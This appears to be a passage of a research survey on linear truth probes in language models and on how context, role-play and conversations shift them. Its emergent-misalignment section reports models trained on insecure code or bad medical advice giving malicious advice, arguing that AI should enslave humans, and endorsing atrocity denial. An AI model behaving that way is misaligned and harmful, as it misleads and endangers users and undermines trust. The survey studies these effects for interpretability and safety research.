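E2 is harder to interpret on the science questions, because the unrelated premises there are distractors on nearby topics. One of them, in a question about visibility in fog, states that clouds and dust block visible light, which a careful reader might reasonably take into account. Relevance can't explain a response to random letters, so some of the movement after a label is probably a general reaction to having more text in the prompt. A study that only compares a bare statement with a labelled one will count that reaction as an effect of the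 label.

### How far context turns the truth vector

*How Context Shapes Truth* measures the effect of context on the truth direction itself, in four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, the prompt tells the model either to support it or to refute it, with or without a relevant passage. One of the two resulting completions is true and the other false. The truth vector for a statement is the activation just before the model writes the true completion minus the activation just before it writes the false one. If v is this vector without the passage and v′ is the vector with it, the angle between them is

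θ = arccos[ v · v′ / (|v| |v′|) ].

The study also compares their lengths. A ratio above 1 means that the passage moved the true and false cases further apart.

In early layers, the two vectors are nearly at right angles. The angle between them then shrinks, starting around layer 9 in the two larger models and reaching its minimum near layer 15. In the smaller models, the minimum comes between layers 20 and 25. In later layers the angle mostly levels off, but in three of the four models it grows again for two datasets. One contains fact-checks of political claims, and the other, ConflictQA-Counter, contains passages written to contradict what a model has learned.

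Contradicting passages consistently produced larger angles than passages that agreed with stored knowledge. They were also longer, averaging 82 words compared with 51, but length can't explain the whole effect. In the final layer of the Llama model, a contradicting passage turned the vector 18 to 22 degrees further than several kinds of random text of the same length did. The difference was 15 to 17 degrees for Mistral and smaller for the other two models. In one of those two, it disappeared when the random text came from Wikipedia. According to the study's limitations section, these models may not have known the facts that the passages were meant to contradict.

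An angle can't show that the contradiction changed which completion the model represents as true. Suppose a vector is (2, 0) without context. With context it might become (2, 3.46) or (1, 1.73), both at 60 degrees to the original. In the first case, the original direction still separates the true completion from the false one by 2, and the context has added a difference along another direction. In the second case, the separation has halved. The original direction would rank the two completions the wrong way round only if the angle exceeded 90 degrees.

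A more basic problem with reading a verdict from these angles is that, for a single statement, neither the angle nor the ratio of lengths depends on which completion is true. If we had the ground truth wrong for a statement and swapped its "true" and "false" completions, v and v′ would both change sign, and the angle and ratio would stay the same. The two numbers measure how a passage changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it. A contradicting passage evidently changes that difference more, but the model could be accepting the passage, resisting it or registering a conflict.

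An instruction can change a truth direction even if it makes no claim about the world. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that asking a model to assess whether statements are correct changed the geometry of the fitted probes and how well they generalized to other tasks.

### From plain facts to answers in a passage

Bao and colleagues fitted probes on plain factual statements, using Llama-3.1-8B, and then applied the same probes to answers supported by a passage. They tested science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) and summaries of news articles (XSum). The probes generally separated right answers from wrong ones on all three, and tended to do better when the prompt listed the possible answers or included worked examples.

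This is consistent with one direction covering both stored facts and facts in the context, but the two question sets don't establish it, because their passages are ordinary informative texts that usually agree with the world. A probe that tracked only the model's stored knowledge could do well on them even if the passages had no influence. News summaries are a better test, since a model is less likely to know the details of a particular article. However, the true summaries came from the original dataset and the false ones largely from automatic summarisation systems, so differences in style could help the probe. Passages with false content would settle whether the direction covers both, but Bao and colleagues didn't use any.

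Bao and colleagues also tested worked examples with false content. Using multiple-choice exam questions, they compared five correct examples with two correct ones followed by three incorrect ones. The probes performed almost identically with both sets. Bao and colleagues conclude that a probe responds to the final question and answer, and that the earlier examples serve only as context.

That seems to conflict with Ravfogel and colleagues' finding that false sentences lower a model's confidence in later true ones, but the experiments differ in several ways. AUROC, one of the main measures here, would not detect a drop that affected right and wrong answers equally. The incorrect examples also came after two correct ones, so the prompt was not consistently false. And a wrong answer to an exam question has little bearing on the next question, whereas Schouten and colleagues' premises were chosen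 for their relevance to the hypothesis.

Another experiment by Bao and colleagues gives a reason to rely less on the Llama 2 results. They fitted probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. A truth direction that worked for both would classify "Paris is not the capital of France" as false. They counted a probe as successful if its AUROC was above 0.5, which is only better than chance. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. If smaller models don't represent truth consistently even when a statement is simply negated, their responses to "incorrect" are a poor guide to how a much more capable model would handle a falsity label.

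### Statements that are neither true nor false

Marking a premise "incorrect" may make the hypothesis false, or it may only remove the reason for believing it. A probe with two classes has to express both cases as a lower probability of truth. SNLI hypotheses also describe pictures the model hasn't seen, so it can't know whether they are true without a premise.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) adds a third class, "neither", to "true" and "false". Its dataset combines statements about invented entities, such as "the city of Staakess is in Marbate", with true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The method treats a sentence as a set of tokens, only a few of which are informative. It finds the most informative tokens and fits three linear probes, each separating one class from the rest. It then combines the three scores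 to produce a set of labels that should contain the right one with a chosen probability.

Across 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, this method outperformed two-class probes. Those probes often confidently classified invented statements as true or false, even though they could abstain when uncertain.

The "true" and "false" directions were also not opposites. Their effective rank, which would be close to 1 if they lay on one line, averaged 1.93 out of a possible 2. A falsity label could therefore, in principle, move a claim towards "false" without moving it away from "true", or the reverse. When a probe's score for a labelled claim falls, we'd want to know whether the "false" signal rose, the "true" signal weakened, or the claim moved towards "neither".

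The third signal may be partly a reaction to unfamiliar names. "Staakess" looks strange in any sentence, whereas a model may lack information about whether an obscure claim is true even when every word in it is familiar. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation as stand-ins for real ignorance. In related work, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that shifts in assumptions involving unfamiliar synthetic statements generally made models' truth judgments less stable than shifts involving familiar fiction did, especially in their answers.

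Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad didn't vary the context or the instructions, so their results don't show how "The next statement is false" affects each of the three signals.

### Reading two verdicts from one story

A character in a story may believe a claim that the narrator has shown to be false, so a single label cannot record both whether the claim is true in the story and whether the character believes it. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses such stories to look for representations of both at the same position in a prompt.

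In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in some versions but not in others. The prompt ends with a statement about what is in the pitcher.

| Does Noor see the swap? | Final statement | True in the story? | True according to Noor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
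| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

The design crosses two factors, so knowing only which milk the statement names, or only whether Noor saw the swap, doesn't tell us whether Noor would agree. A linear probe that merely detected the words "does not see" would score 50% on Noor's belief. To do better, it needs activations in which the model has already combined the two pieces of information.

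Zhu and colleagues fitted probes to each of Mistral-7B's attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, at the last token of the prompt. Probes on many heads predicted what was true in the story. Most did no better than chance at predicting what the character believed, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. On some heads, a single four-way probe recovered both what was true and what the character believed. The model could thus represent a statement as true in the story and false for Noor in the same head at the same token.

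Mistral made poor use of this in its answers. When asked what the character believed, it was right in 95% of cases where the character had seen the change, but in only 33% where the character had missed it. Zhu and colleagues then shifted the activations along the direction for "true for the character, false in the story". Accuracy rose to 66% where the character had missed the change and fell to 85% where the character had seen it. Shifting along a random direction had almost no effect.

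Zhu and colleagues describe the omniscient verdict as the model's own belief, but both verdicts come from the context. The model had no prior knowledge of what was in Noor's pitcher, and the story supplied both the facts and the character's mistake. The experiment shows that a model can keep two accounts within a text separate. This is encouraging for the idea that a model can also separate text from memory, but doesn't demonstrate it.

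Later work has extended the result to more models and tested its stability. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, by Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, found that larger size and fine-tuning both improved the representation of other people's beliefs, and used control tasks to rule out some spurious explanations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that in this line of research the omniscient view is fairly stable, but the representation of a character's belief shifts with prompt changes that shouldn't matter. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) recovered both perspectives from attention heads in models that process video.

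### Storing a value and choosing whose it is

A probe shows that two verdicts are readable, but it doesn't show how the model selects between them. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied this selection using stories such as one where Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. They copied activations from one run of Llama-3-70B to another and observed how the answer changed.

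Suppose the model is about to answer "coffee", and its activation at the last token is replaced with one from a second story, where the answer is "tea" and the order of the characters is reversed. If the replacement is made after layer 56, the model answers "tea". If it is made between layers 34 and 52, the model answers "beer", which was not the answer in either story. This makes sense if the activation in those layers contains a pointer to the first or second drink rather than the drink itself. The model would then use the pointer to retrieve the drink in that position in the original story.

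A probe for "coffee" at the last token could therefore fail at layer 40 even when the model goes on to answer correctly. Failing to find a verdict at one position doesn't show that the model no longer represents it.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, investigated where the difference between belief and reality is located inside a language model. Their prompts give a character's belief and the contrasting fact, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In three families of models with around 7 billion parameters, they searched for small sets of directions in the activations that they could swap between prompts to control the answer.

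They found two separate mechanisms. One holds the colour. Swapping it changes the answer about reality nearly as much as the answer about Anna's belief, with 89–95% of the effect carrying over, so it doesn't seem to mark the colour as believed or real. The other operates at the question in the prompt and selects which of the two accounts to read. Swapping it changes the answer from Anna's colour to the real colour, or the reverse, without bringing in a colour from the other prompt.

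*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a companion paper, found a similar arrangement for fiction, hypothetical situations and the past. Directions that controlled the choice for one kind of context also controlled it for the others, and 71–89% of the effect carried over, depending on the model family. Simple probes could recover both the real colour and the alternative one when the prompt mentioned the object again.

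If falsity labels work this way, a model may store a claim's content and apply the label only when a question calls for it, rather than attaching a lasting "false" mark to the claim when it reads the label. A truth probe on the claim's last word could then give a high score even if the model later used the label correctly. This is speculative, because neither paper tested falsity labels and their prompts are built from a small set of templates. The model also has no stored knowledge about the colours of imaginary cups. A prompt such as "Anna believes the capital of France is Lyon", with no mention of Paris, would reveal more, because the model would have to take Anna's answer from the text and the real one from its weights.

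### The missing combinations

Separating the effect of the text from that of the model's memory requires affirming and denying both claims the model knows to be true and claims it knows to be false. None of these experiments does all of this. Schouten and colleagues' science premises are nearly all true, so they can show what happens when a text denies a fact but not when it affirms a falsehood. The stories about Noor include every combination, but the model has no stored facts about their content. The contradicting passages in *How Context Shapes Truth* do conflict with what the model has memorized, but the angle the paper measures can't show whether the text or the memory had the stronger effect.

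Prompts in which the true bit and the required answer differ belong in a probe's fitting data as well as its test set. When Jayabahu included such prompts in the fitting data, the probe recovered the true bit with an AUROC of 1.0 in the final layer. The improvement required labelled examples of these prompts and a larger fitting set, and Jayabahu did not establish that the model used the signal the probe found.

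A similar experiment on falsity labels should score both the labelled claim and the claims that follow from it. Attaching the same label to gibberish would show how much of the change in scores comes from the label's words alone. The experiment could show that a model holds both verdicts while reading a single prompt, but it would not test what happens when a user declares an "opposite day" and the model has to maintain the reversal through a whole conversation.

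## Conversations and role-play: does the truth signal follow the part being played?

A conversation can lead a model to spend many turns defending, in its own words, a claim it would ordinarily reject. Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on what happens to the truth signal in such cases. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues found that answers on the topic of a conversation can move from one side of a truth direction to the other within a few turns. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Benjamin Sturgeon, David Africa and Sid Black found that when a model speaks as Charles Darwin, it asserts outdated science but its truth probe's output barely changes.

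### Scoring both answers to a question

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an instruction-tuned open model. They used two kinds of yes-or-no question. Generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, have answers that no conversation should change. Conversation-relevant questions concern the topic under discussion, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) after a conversation about machine consciousness.

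For each question, they wrote first "Yes" and then "No" into the model's turn and recorded the activations at that word. Gemma didn't have to choose, so they could see how it represented the right and the wrong answer alike. They fitted a logistic regression on generic questions to find a factuality direction. If φ(q, a) is the regression's score for answer a to question q, before σ turns it into a probability, the margin is

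margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where a⁺ is the factual answer, a⁻ is the other one, and the sum runs over all the questions in a set.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 on the question about sound. The question then adds 5 to the margin, and it still adds 5 if a conversation lowers both scores by 4. Its contribution becomes negative only when "Yes" scores higher than "No". The margin, like AUROC, is unaffected by a drop that is equal for right and wrong answers, but it also depends on the size of each gap, which AUROC does not, so a few large reversals can outweigh many small correct gaps.

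### Why opposite day went into the fitting data

Lampinen and colleagues began with a short prompt in which the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model plays along by replying that it is not opposite day. It then gives two reversed answers, saying that the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun.

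They first used a direction fitted on questions with no earlier text. The gap between factual and non-factual answers to new questions shrank after the announcement and reversed after the examples. The gap also reversed for an ethics direction fitted the same way, and both results recurred in a second model, Qwen3 14B.

This direction may have been tracking the answer the task required, which matches the factual answer on every question outside the game. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the fitting data, still labelled by the facts. They also chose the layer partly by how well the new direction worked during the game. Gemma got only 11.8% of general questions right on opposite day, so a direction that still tracks the facts during the game is separating them from Gemma's answers. As in Jayabahu's game, this required labelled examples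 from the situation in which the facts and the model's answers differ.

### Topics that change sides

They then used this sturdier direction on two longer conversations. In one, which Shanahan and Singler published in 2024, a model talks about its own consciousness. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras, which are energy centres in some Indian traditions, and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma had produced neither conversation, but the researchers placed the text in its context as though it had written the model's lines.

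The margin for generic questions stayed roughly where it was. For questions about the conversation's topic it became negative, so the factual answers now lay further towards the "false" side than the wrong ones. The reversal appeared at about the depth where factuality first becomes readable, roughly a third of the way through the model, and persisted through the later layers. Gemma's own answers changed in much the same pattern:

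| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The result is harder to interpret because Gemma's answers match the direction. Including opposite day in the fitting data rules out a direction that only follows an instruction to invert, but not one that follows the answer Gemma would give for other reasons. After the chakras conversation, Gemma would give the wrong answer every time. Lampinen and colleagues saw similar reversals whether or not they had included opposite day.

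Nobody knows for certain whether "No" is the right answer to all of the consciousness questions, so the chakras conversation is the better test. However, Gemma's accuracy on the chakras questions was only 77.8% to begin with, and a model's weakly held answers may change more easily than those it gets right 99% of the time.

Contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without labels, did no better. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that correctly classified at least 90% of new generic questions when no text came before them. After a long conversation, many of the directions from these runs did worse than chance even on generic questions.

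### Replays, arguments and open fiction

To check whether it matters if Gemma writes the model's lines itself, Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma directly, repeating the user's side as closely as they could. The answers about consciousness changed sides much as they had in the replay.

In another test, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, one for and one against. After a few turns, Gemma's factuality direction swung back and forth depending on which copy it was speaking as. Both sides' arguments were in the context throughout, so the total amount of text for or against consciousness can't explain the swings. The role Gemma had to continue, however, changed from one turn to the next.

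A correction also had a fast effect. The researchers ended the chakras conversation with one more exchange, in which the user asks the model to review its behaviour and the model criticises what it has said. The margin for chakra questions moved substantially back towards the facts but stayed below zero. The margin for generic questions unexpectedly shrank, though Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. Lampinen and colleagues hypothesise that a model that has just criticised itself may be less confident in general.

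Openly fictional stories had a much weaker effect. In these prompts, a user asks for a story and the model writes one. A story about a civilisation living inside the sun hardly changed the margin for questions about its content. A story about a language model with Gemma's name becoming conscious changed it somewhat more, but still far less than the conversation on the same subject. Both stories appear in the model's own turn, so writing a false claim there isn't enough to produce the reversal. The stories probably had less effect because the request for a story marks everything in it as pretence. However, there were only two stories, and they differ from the conversations in more than their framing.

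The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but somewhat weaker changes, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little reliable change. The smallest model may be worse at using a long context, so this result doesn't show that its truth signal is more robust in any useful sense.

### Asking a model to be Darwin

Sturgeon and colleagues chose historical characters because it is fairly clear what such a character would have believed. They studied 15, including Darwin, Marie Curie, Thucydides and a generic Victorian spiritualist, and generated 120 statements per character for each category. Their own examples for Darwin show the four main ones:

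| | Darwin would endorse | Darwin would reject |
|---|---|---|
| False today | Era-believed: the luminiferous aether transmits light | Era-false: the Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Era-true: species evolve by natural selection | Era-disbelieved: the continents drift |

The main comparison is between era-believed and era-false statements. Both kinds are false and cover similar topics, so a probe for truth in the world should score them alike, while a signal that follows the character's beliefs should rise only for the era-believed ones.

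They put Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen 3 8B into character in four ways. The lightest was a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that described the character's period, manner and knowledge. The second gave the model up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life without naming the character. The third, persona finetuning, trained the model on 300 answers written in character. The fourth and most thorough method came from *Open Character Training* (2025). It starts from a handwritten description of the character, trains the model to prefer in-character answers to its ordinary ones, and then trains it on reflections the model writes about itself as the character.

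The probe was trained on Marks and Tegmark's templated sentences about cities, translations and numbers. Some of their datasets negate these sentences or join two of them with "and" or "or". In Llama-2-70B, truth and the probability of the text had a correlation of 0.85 for the city statements but −0.63 for their negations, so a probe that works on both can't be relying only on how likely a sentence is. This matters for era-believed claims, which appear in old books and sound far more plausible than a random falsehood.

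Sturgeon and colleagues fitted their probe on 800 true and 800 false statements, presented as bare text. They then placed each test statement in the user's turn and read the activation at its last token.

### Calibrated lift and the small effect of role-play

Chat formatting and training can shift all of a probe's scores, so the researchers rescaled them. If r(s) is the raw score of statement s, and m_F and m_T are the mean scores of known false and true statements in the same model, then

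z(s) = [r(s) − m_F] / (m_T − m_F).

The average false statement has a z of 0 and the average true one has a z of 1. The calibrated lift is the change in the mean z of a set of false claims after an intervention. A lift of 0.05 means that the claims moved, on average, 5% of the way from the average false statement to the average true one. Because training can rotate the truth direction, the researchers refitted the probe on each finetuned model before computing its lift.

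Persona finetuning raised era-believed claims by only 0.05 in Llama, even though the finetuned model identified itself as the character 98.4% of the time. The claims ended up at 0.43 on the scale, compared with 0.86 for era-true statements. Most of the 0.43 predated the training, presumably because a modern model also represents superseded theories as partly true.

Role-play did have some effect on the truth signal. At layer 56, the system prompt raised the scores of era-believed claims by 0.86 relative to era-false ones, in the original probe's raw units, and this gap was positive for all 15 characters. But the size and even the sign of such gaps depend on the scoring. At the same layer, the gap for persona finetuning was 0.93 in the original probe's raw units and −0.029 with a refitted probe on the calibrated scale. The biographical prompts are weaker evidence because, even with 32 facts,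 Llama took on the character's identity in only about half of its answers.

The researchers also fitted a probe to tell era-believed claims from era-false ones. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). This seems like an arrangement that would let a model represent both what is true and what the character would say. However, superseded theories and invented errors also differ in wording and familiarity, so the probe could be detecting those differences rather than whether anyone would endorse the claims.

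### Emergent misalignment as a change in the truth signal

For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues trained models to exhibit emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect after training on insecure code. In their original report, *Emergent Misalignment*, GPT-4o gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans after this training. The effect did not appear when the training data included a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a security class.

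Sturgeon and colleagues mainly used bad medical advice as training data. They scored the resulting models on false claims in 13 categories, including Holocaust denial and praise for the perpetrators of atrocities.

They also tested whether models would stand by what they had said, using a challenge adapted from Slocum and colleagues' belief tests. They put a false claim in the model's mouth and had the user reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A further question tested whether the model would reason from the claim. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

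| Training | Rise in the truth signal | Claim defended under challenge | Claim used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona finetuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | about +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rises are not strictly comparable. The figure for character training is the gap between era-believed and era-false claims at layer 30. At layer 56 the same gap is 0.201. With the original probe, not refitted, the gap at layer 56 was only about 0.04, but recalibrating that probe's scores raised it to 0.39. Because these estimates vary so much, the direction of the change is clearer than its size. Character training also made the model deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the base model did.

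The 0.28 figure for emergent misalignment is an average over the two categories about historical atrocities, while the behavioural rates cover all 13 categories. Scores for claims in the ordinary factual categories rose by only 0.01. Some of the atrocity claims are value judgments, such as calling Hitler a visionary leader, so a higher score on them might reflect approval more than belief. But denials of historical atrocities are factual claims, and their scores rose by 0.29. The rise was 0.48 when the researchers used the original model's probe and scale, so refitting doesn't explain it.

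The amount of training doesn't explain the difference either. After 7,049 training examples each, Llama's lift was 0.44 for emergent misalignment and 0.17 for ordinary character finetuning.

The defence rates are weaker evidence about the truth signal than the table suggests. The misaligned models defended false claims at high rates in every category, including the factual controls, where the signal had hardly changed. Sturgeon and colleagues interpret this as general rigidity. The persona-finetuned models were more likely to defend claims with higher probe scores when challenged, but the correlation was only 0.21. It was also based on probe scores from layer 30, where the bare-text probe separates true from false statements in chat format no better than chance.

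A model that fails to defend a claim may still be playing its part. When challenged about the aether, the model playing Darwin replied, "I confess I am no physicist," and withdrew the claim, still speaking like a Victorian.

### What could explain the conflict

The two studies differ in almost every respect that might matter:

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
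| Claims | Model consciousness, chakras | Outdated science and history |
| Fitting data | Yes-or-no questions, some on opposite day | Bare statements |
| Position read | "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn | Last token of a statement in the user's turn |
| Context or training | The model argues for related claims | A character's identity, life or way of speaking |

They also use different measures. The margin compares two answers to one question, while the lift tracks only false claims. But this can't explain the whole conflict, because a full reversal like the one in the chakras conversation would have been easy to see on either measure.

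Larger Gemma models showed larger shifts, so Llama 3.3 70B, which is bigger than any of them, would be expected to shift even more. Sturgeon and colleagues instead found it stable. But Ying and colleagues told the same model to "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" and read its activations over true and false statements in its own turn. Probes fitted on ordinary truths had an AUROC of only about 0.55, so a short role prompt can disable a fact-based truth probe even in this model.

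**The type of claim.** Gemma's general knowledge stayed stable in both conversations, and claims about the aether and continental drift may be closer to general knowledge than to questions about qualia, which could explain part of the difference. But the era-believed claims were supposed to be what the character would care about, and half of them came from the character's own field. Ying and colleagues' dishonest speaker also affected ordinary factual statements. The part being played may matter here, because a dishonest speaker knows the facts and avoids them, whereas Darwin is sincerely wrong about a few.

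A direction fitted on answers to questions might pick up "the right thing to reply" more easily than one fitted on bare statements, but using bare statements did not prevent this in Ying and colleagues' experiment. A probe fitted on all their datasets together also worked on the dishonest speaker, but this doesn't mean that it had recovered the facts. Their labels count a true statement from the dishonest speaker as a lie, since the user asked for falsehoods, so the combined probe had to learn a label that switches with the prompt. By contrast, Lampinen and colleagues kept the factual labels when they added opposite day.

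**The position where activations are read** is a stronger candidate. Marks and Tegmark gave Llama-2-13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether it was true. They then replaced individual activations with ones from a run about Toronto, where the statement is true. The replacements affected the answer in three places: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt, where the model is about to reply. They took the activations at the end of the statement to represent its truth and those at the end of the prompt to represent the model's answer.

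Sturgeon and colleagues read activations at the end of a statement that the user makes, which the character has no reason to endorse. Lampinen and colleagues read them at a word that both completes a claim and is the model's own reply, so the activations could contain a verdict on each. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told models to assess statements incorrectly and read activations just before the answer. Probes on those activations predicted the instructed answer. But that answer was always the reverse of the truth, so a probe fitted under this instruction would succeed equally well by reading the truth and reversing it.

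Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results do not change significantly when they rescore the statements using Slocum and colleagues' method, which places each statement in the model's turn. If so, a statement's position alone can't explain the conflict. However, the appendix they cite for this check instead describes a test of whether refitting the probe matters, and gives no rescored results. Moving a statement into the model's turn is also only half of what Lampinen and colleagues did, because their conversations had already committed the model to a view.

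The truth signal may depend on **whether the model has already argued for the claim**, which fits more of the evidence than the other explanations do. In the conversations about chakras and consciousness, the model's earlier turns assert the disputed claims or close relatives of them. The Darwin material contains no comparable assertions. The system prompt gives the character's period and manner, the short biographical facts describe a life, and the finetuning answers respond to questions such as "Who are you?" or which smell brings back a memory. The probe score for the aether therefore tests whether taking on Darwin's persona is enough by itself to make the model represent the aether as real, and apparently it isn't.

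*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) offers independent evidence that a model's own earlier answers have a special influence on its answers to later questions. Removing a single direction from the activations stopped this effect in all 22 models tested. Lampinen and colleagues' replays are consistent with this, since a model can't easily distinguish a line it wrote from one that someone placed in its turn.

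But earlier assertions can't be the whole explanation. The stories were also in the model's turn and had little effect, so earlier claims apparently matter only if the model makes them in earnest. And Ying and colleagues' dishonest speaker had asserted nothing beforehand. The prompt called for falsehoods in general, which may work more like opposite day than like a long argument.

A direct test would have one model play Darwin and defend the aether for ten turns, then measure the truth signal on the same statement in the user's turn and in the model's. A second version could present the same ten turns as a scene from a play. Neither team ran this test, so the role of earlier assertions remains a plausible inference.

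### Opinions in long contexts

The effect of long contexts on what models say is easier to measure. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions, gave them a long task, and asked again. In some tasks, two models debated moral dilemmas and borderline safety requests, or one tried to persuade the other. In others, a model read political books and articles or researched a political topic online.

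GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions after ten rounds of debate, and 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with factual information. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 24.9% and 27.2%. Reading had smaller effects, the largest of which was a 27.2% shift in Grok 4's political positions, and online research changed stated positions even less. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers chose safety requests on which the two models initially disagreed.

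They also measured behaviour by giving the models tasks where choosing a tool implied a position. After debate, GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 40.0%. Stated positions tended to shift early in a persuasive conversation, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation continued. If stated positions were only polite agreement with the last speaker, we wouldn't expect the models' actions to follow them to this extent.

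One of Geng and colleagues' tests bears on whether a context has to assert a claim to change a model's view of it. They masked up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each survey question, but this did not consistently reduce the shifts in the models' positions. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed position in 90% of the selected cases after reading the full text and in 83–90% with the closest sentences masked. The researchers conclude that the overall framing of the text matters more than specific information.

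This counts somewhat against the idea that a model must have been shown the claim itself. But a political book of up to 80,000 words argues for its outlook on nearly every page, so many related assertions would have remained after the masking. The questions were also about values and policy, where no answer is simply true, and Geng and colleagues made no internal measurements. A model's position on gun control could change while the output of a probe for plain facts stayed the same.

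### A role or a belief?

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the large shifts they found in the truth signal as role-play. In the argument about consciousness, the signal changed with each speaker, and it seems strange to say that Gemma changed its mind every turn. Replayed conversations shifted the signal about as much as real ones, and a single self-critical exchange undid much of the shift. On their reading, the model reorganises its representations to suit the part it is continuing, while its underlying knowledge stays the same.

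Sturgeon and colleagues instead treat a stable truth signal as the mark of role-play, because a model that is only acting should still represent the facts internally. When the signal shifts, as it does after emergent misalignment and to some extent after deeper character training, they take this as evidence that the model's worldview has changed. They suggest that a historical character is a role the model already contains and can adopt without changing its other knowledge. On their account, a model that contradicts itself between two contexts may not be lying, since it may have adopted different beliefs in each.

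By that standard, Gemma would count as believing what it says at the end of the chakras conversation, which Lampinen and colleagues deny. The disagreement is partly about what counts as belief, but it also shows a limit of probing. We can't use a shift in the truth signal to determine whether the model has adopted a role or a belief, because both teams allow for such a shift and explain it differently.

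How long the shift lasts is more informative. Gemma's changes depended on text in the context, so a user could undo them by starting a new chat, and even one further exchange could reverse much of them. Emergent misalignment is in the weights, so it carries over into new conversations that contain no trace of what caused it, and only further training will remove it. This difference doesn't settle whether a misaligned model is playing a part, since one could describe it as playing a part that its weights now select by default.

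Context also affects attempts to control a model through its activations. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction to activations just before the answer, and found that pushing Gemma along it could have one effect with no earlier text and the opposite effect after the chakras conversation. The effect of a direction can therefore change within a single chat, even though the model's weights stay the same.

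## Tracing the parts of the network that carry memory and context

A typical test prompt makes a false claim and then asks about it: "The capital of France is Lyon. Q: What is the capital of France? A:". The model can copy "Lyon" from the prompt or recall "Paris" from its weights. A probe may find both answers in the model's activations without showing which one the model uses or which part of the network supplied it. To find out, researchers change the activations and see how the answer changes.

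### Changing activations in the Lyon prompt

Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. At each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then brings in a weighted mix of their information. When the model reaches "A:", one head may put most of its weight on "Lyon" and add information that makes "Lyon" the likelier answer. Another may attend to "France" in the question, where information about Paris has already built up. The simplest way to test a head is to knock it out by setting its output to zero. If "Paris" then becomes more likely relative to "Lyon", the head was contributing to the answer "Lyon".

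Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Researchers first run the model on a prompt that says "The capital of France is Paris" and save one head's output at "A:". They then run the Lyon prompt and substitute the saved output for the head's own. Nothing else has changed, so any difference in the answer comes from that one output. A common way to measure the difference is the margin

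M = log P(Paris) − log P(Lyon).

Suppose the model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.8 and "Paris" 0.1 on the Lyon prompt, so M is −2.1. If the patch moves both probabilities to 0.4, M rises to 0, and that head's output must carry much of the difference between the two runs.

Steering adds a vector v to the residual stream, so that an activation x becomes x + αv, where α sets the strength. Researchers might compute v by taking the average activation on prompts where the model answers from memory and subtracting the average on prompts where it follows the text. If adding v at "A:" changes the answer from "Lyon" to "Paris", the direction can control which source the model relies on. This doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction, because a large α can create activations that no ordinary text would produce.

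### Memory heads and context heads

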